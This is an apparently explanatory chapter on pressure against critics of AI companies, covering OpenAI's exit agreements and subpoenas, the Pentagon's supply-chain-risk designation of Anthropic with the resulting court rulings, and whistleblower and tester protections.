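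The coalition was unusually broad. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the former AISI chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement for faster AI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

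Some signatories had other reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded its competitor xAI, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes the open models that Anthropic had declined to defend in July's industry letter. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Commercial motives cannot explain why so many academics signed, but they are a reason to check each accusation.

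*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center's announcement, criticised the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. Constantin reports that the center cited the promises to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. Anthropic did drop them, but it announced the change openly, so the signatories' claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair in this case.

Critics could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise to pause only because it had published one in its safety policy. The Midas Project similarly accused OpenAI of violating its own published framework with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that hopes to quiet critics with a precise promise may get more criticism later, because outsiders can see when it falls short.

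The statement did not deter investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The statement is also not evidence of how critics reacted to the accord, because the signatories explicitly linked the statement to the share sale.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also penalise criticism. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them from ever criticising the company. According to the Vox report quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it.

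OpenAI could enforce this silence through *vested equity*, a stake in the company that employees have already earned. Its exit documents allowed it to cancel the equity of people who refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Former employees with less conviction or with mortgages to pay might well have signed.

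Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat that it would could keep people quiet.

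Days after the first report, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Journalists and former employees achieved this without any regulator. The change made later criticism safer, including public statements like the one Robinson made when he left in 2026.

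### Subpoenas to campaign groups

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring plan and supported SB 53, California's AI transparency bill. In an account reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about the bill. He accused the company of intimidation, but waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to tell the full story because he did not want to distract from the bill.

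OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called them routine fact-finding, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know about possible conflicts of interest or links to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that he also said companies normally use sheriff's deputies to deliver subpoenas, and that he denied OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

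This is a reasonable explanation for asking Encode about its contacts with Musk, since Encode had filed a brief in the case. It explains less well why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill, and it is weaker still for other groups. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven non-profits received subpoenas and that six of them had no part in the lawsuit. The groups denied taking Musk's money.

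Even a lawful subpoena can hurt a small organisation. If answering one took a lawyer 100 hours at €500 an hour, the €50,000 bill would be a tenth of the budget of a charity that spends €500,000 a year. A similar bill would be negligible for OpenAI. Some of the groups also reported that insurers had refused to cover them.

The subpoenas did not silence the groups that spoke about them. California passed the bill, and a few months later the Midas Project, which had also been subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. But groups that decided not to criticise OpenAI would not have told reporters, so nobody can count them.

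### The price of access

An oversight body can become less critical of a company to keep the access its work requires. A company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model can attach conditions. When METR, an independent testing organisation, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR, so it had a fair reason to check the text for secrets, but readers could not know whether it had asked for other changes.

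The tester also has to consider its access to the next model. If a harsh report would mean losing that access, the tester may soften the wording without being asked, and so may AISI.

Funding from companies can have a similar effect. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the company-funded Partnership on AI in October 2020 and said it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' behaviour. Groups that stay may gain influence in private, but their membership can also make the companies look more accountable than they are.

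Governments can narrow an oversight body's work as well. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government was entitled to set priorities for an institute it paid for, but people worried about biased hiring tools lost a possible ally with unusually good technical staff.

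### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the most serious recent case of a government punishing a critic, the critic was an AI company. Anthropic had let American defence agencies use its Claude models since 2024, but its contracts prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

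On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He might instead use a law on essential defence supplies to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused two days later. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company.

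The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with military operations. It pointed out that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could change the model's behavior. It also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified this as the January operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

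Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a research group that supports Trump's policies, defended the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

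Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on one designation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
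|---|---|---|
| Law | An older law on military purchasing | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated Anthropic's right to a fair process | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The designation stands |

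The two decisions are compatible because the laws define a risk differently. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without having a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

The courts disagreed more directly about whether the government had retaliated. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. The evidence included an email from Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he told Anthropic that a contract was "very close". Lin doubted that Michael would have written this to a company he considered a saboteur. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people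 cannot fully inspect.

The appeals court accepted that the constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but saw no sign that the Pentagon had excluded the company because of it. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law targeted deception and sabotage. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same supply-risk label.

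On this evidence, Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. The Pentagon could have chosen another supplier, which she agreed it was free to do. Barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went much further than protecting military software required. But the appeals court's decision remains in force. Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

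Anthropic remained outspoken. It sued, and Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown while the case continued. The company could afford a long legal fight, although it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of doing business with it.

The designation gives other suppliers more reason not to raise concerns like Anthropic's, and smaller ones may decide to stay quiet. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised these concerns. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers.

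### Protecting people who speak

SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the largest AI developers in California. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act, and the company may not punish them for it. The company must also provide an anonymous way to report internally and tell the person who reported what it has done in response.

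The protection does not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, although other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. It also does not specifically protect someone who goes to a newspaper after the company and the state have ignored a warning.

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act. They protect contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. A person may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. The rules would therefore help a contractor who reported an illegal model to the AI Office, got no response in that time and then went public.

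Both systems work best when the danger is also illegal. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter saying that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, create anonymous reporting channels and let staff speak publicly if those channels failed. Binding safety rules would also help, because an employee who reported a breach could more easily claim protection.

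Outside testers need different rights. A contract could give a company 30 days to correct errors and remove details that would help an attacker, after which the tester could publish without its approval. The company could still protect its secrets, but it could not block embarrassing conclusions. Researchers who test public products without a contract risk having the company close their accounts or sue them. In 2024 more than 100 researchers and other experts asked AI companies for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to do either to people who test in good faith.

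Subpoenas are harder to deal with, because campaign groups sometimes have evidence that courts need. A judge can narrow a request that has little to do with the case, but the group has to pay a lawyer to ask for that. A shared legal defence fund would let a small group challenge a request for its messages about a bill without spending a tenth of its budget.

Long-term funding from several sources would also make watchdogs harder to silence. The trust that Meta funds protects its Oversight Board from a sudden cut, but the board needs more money when the trust runs low. A testing body funded equally by government, industry fees and charities could lose any one of them and still keep two-thirds of its staff. That would let it publish a finding that a minister or an AI company disliked, though it would still need a legal right to examine the next model.
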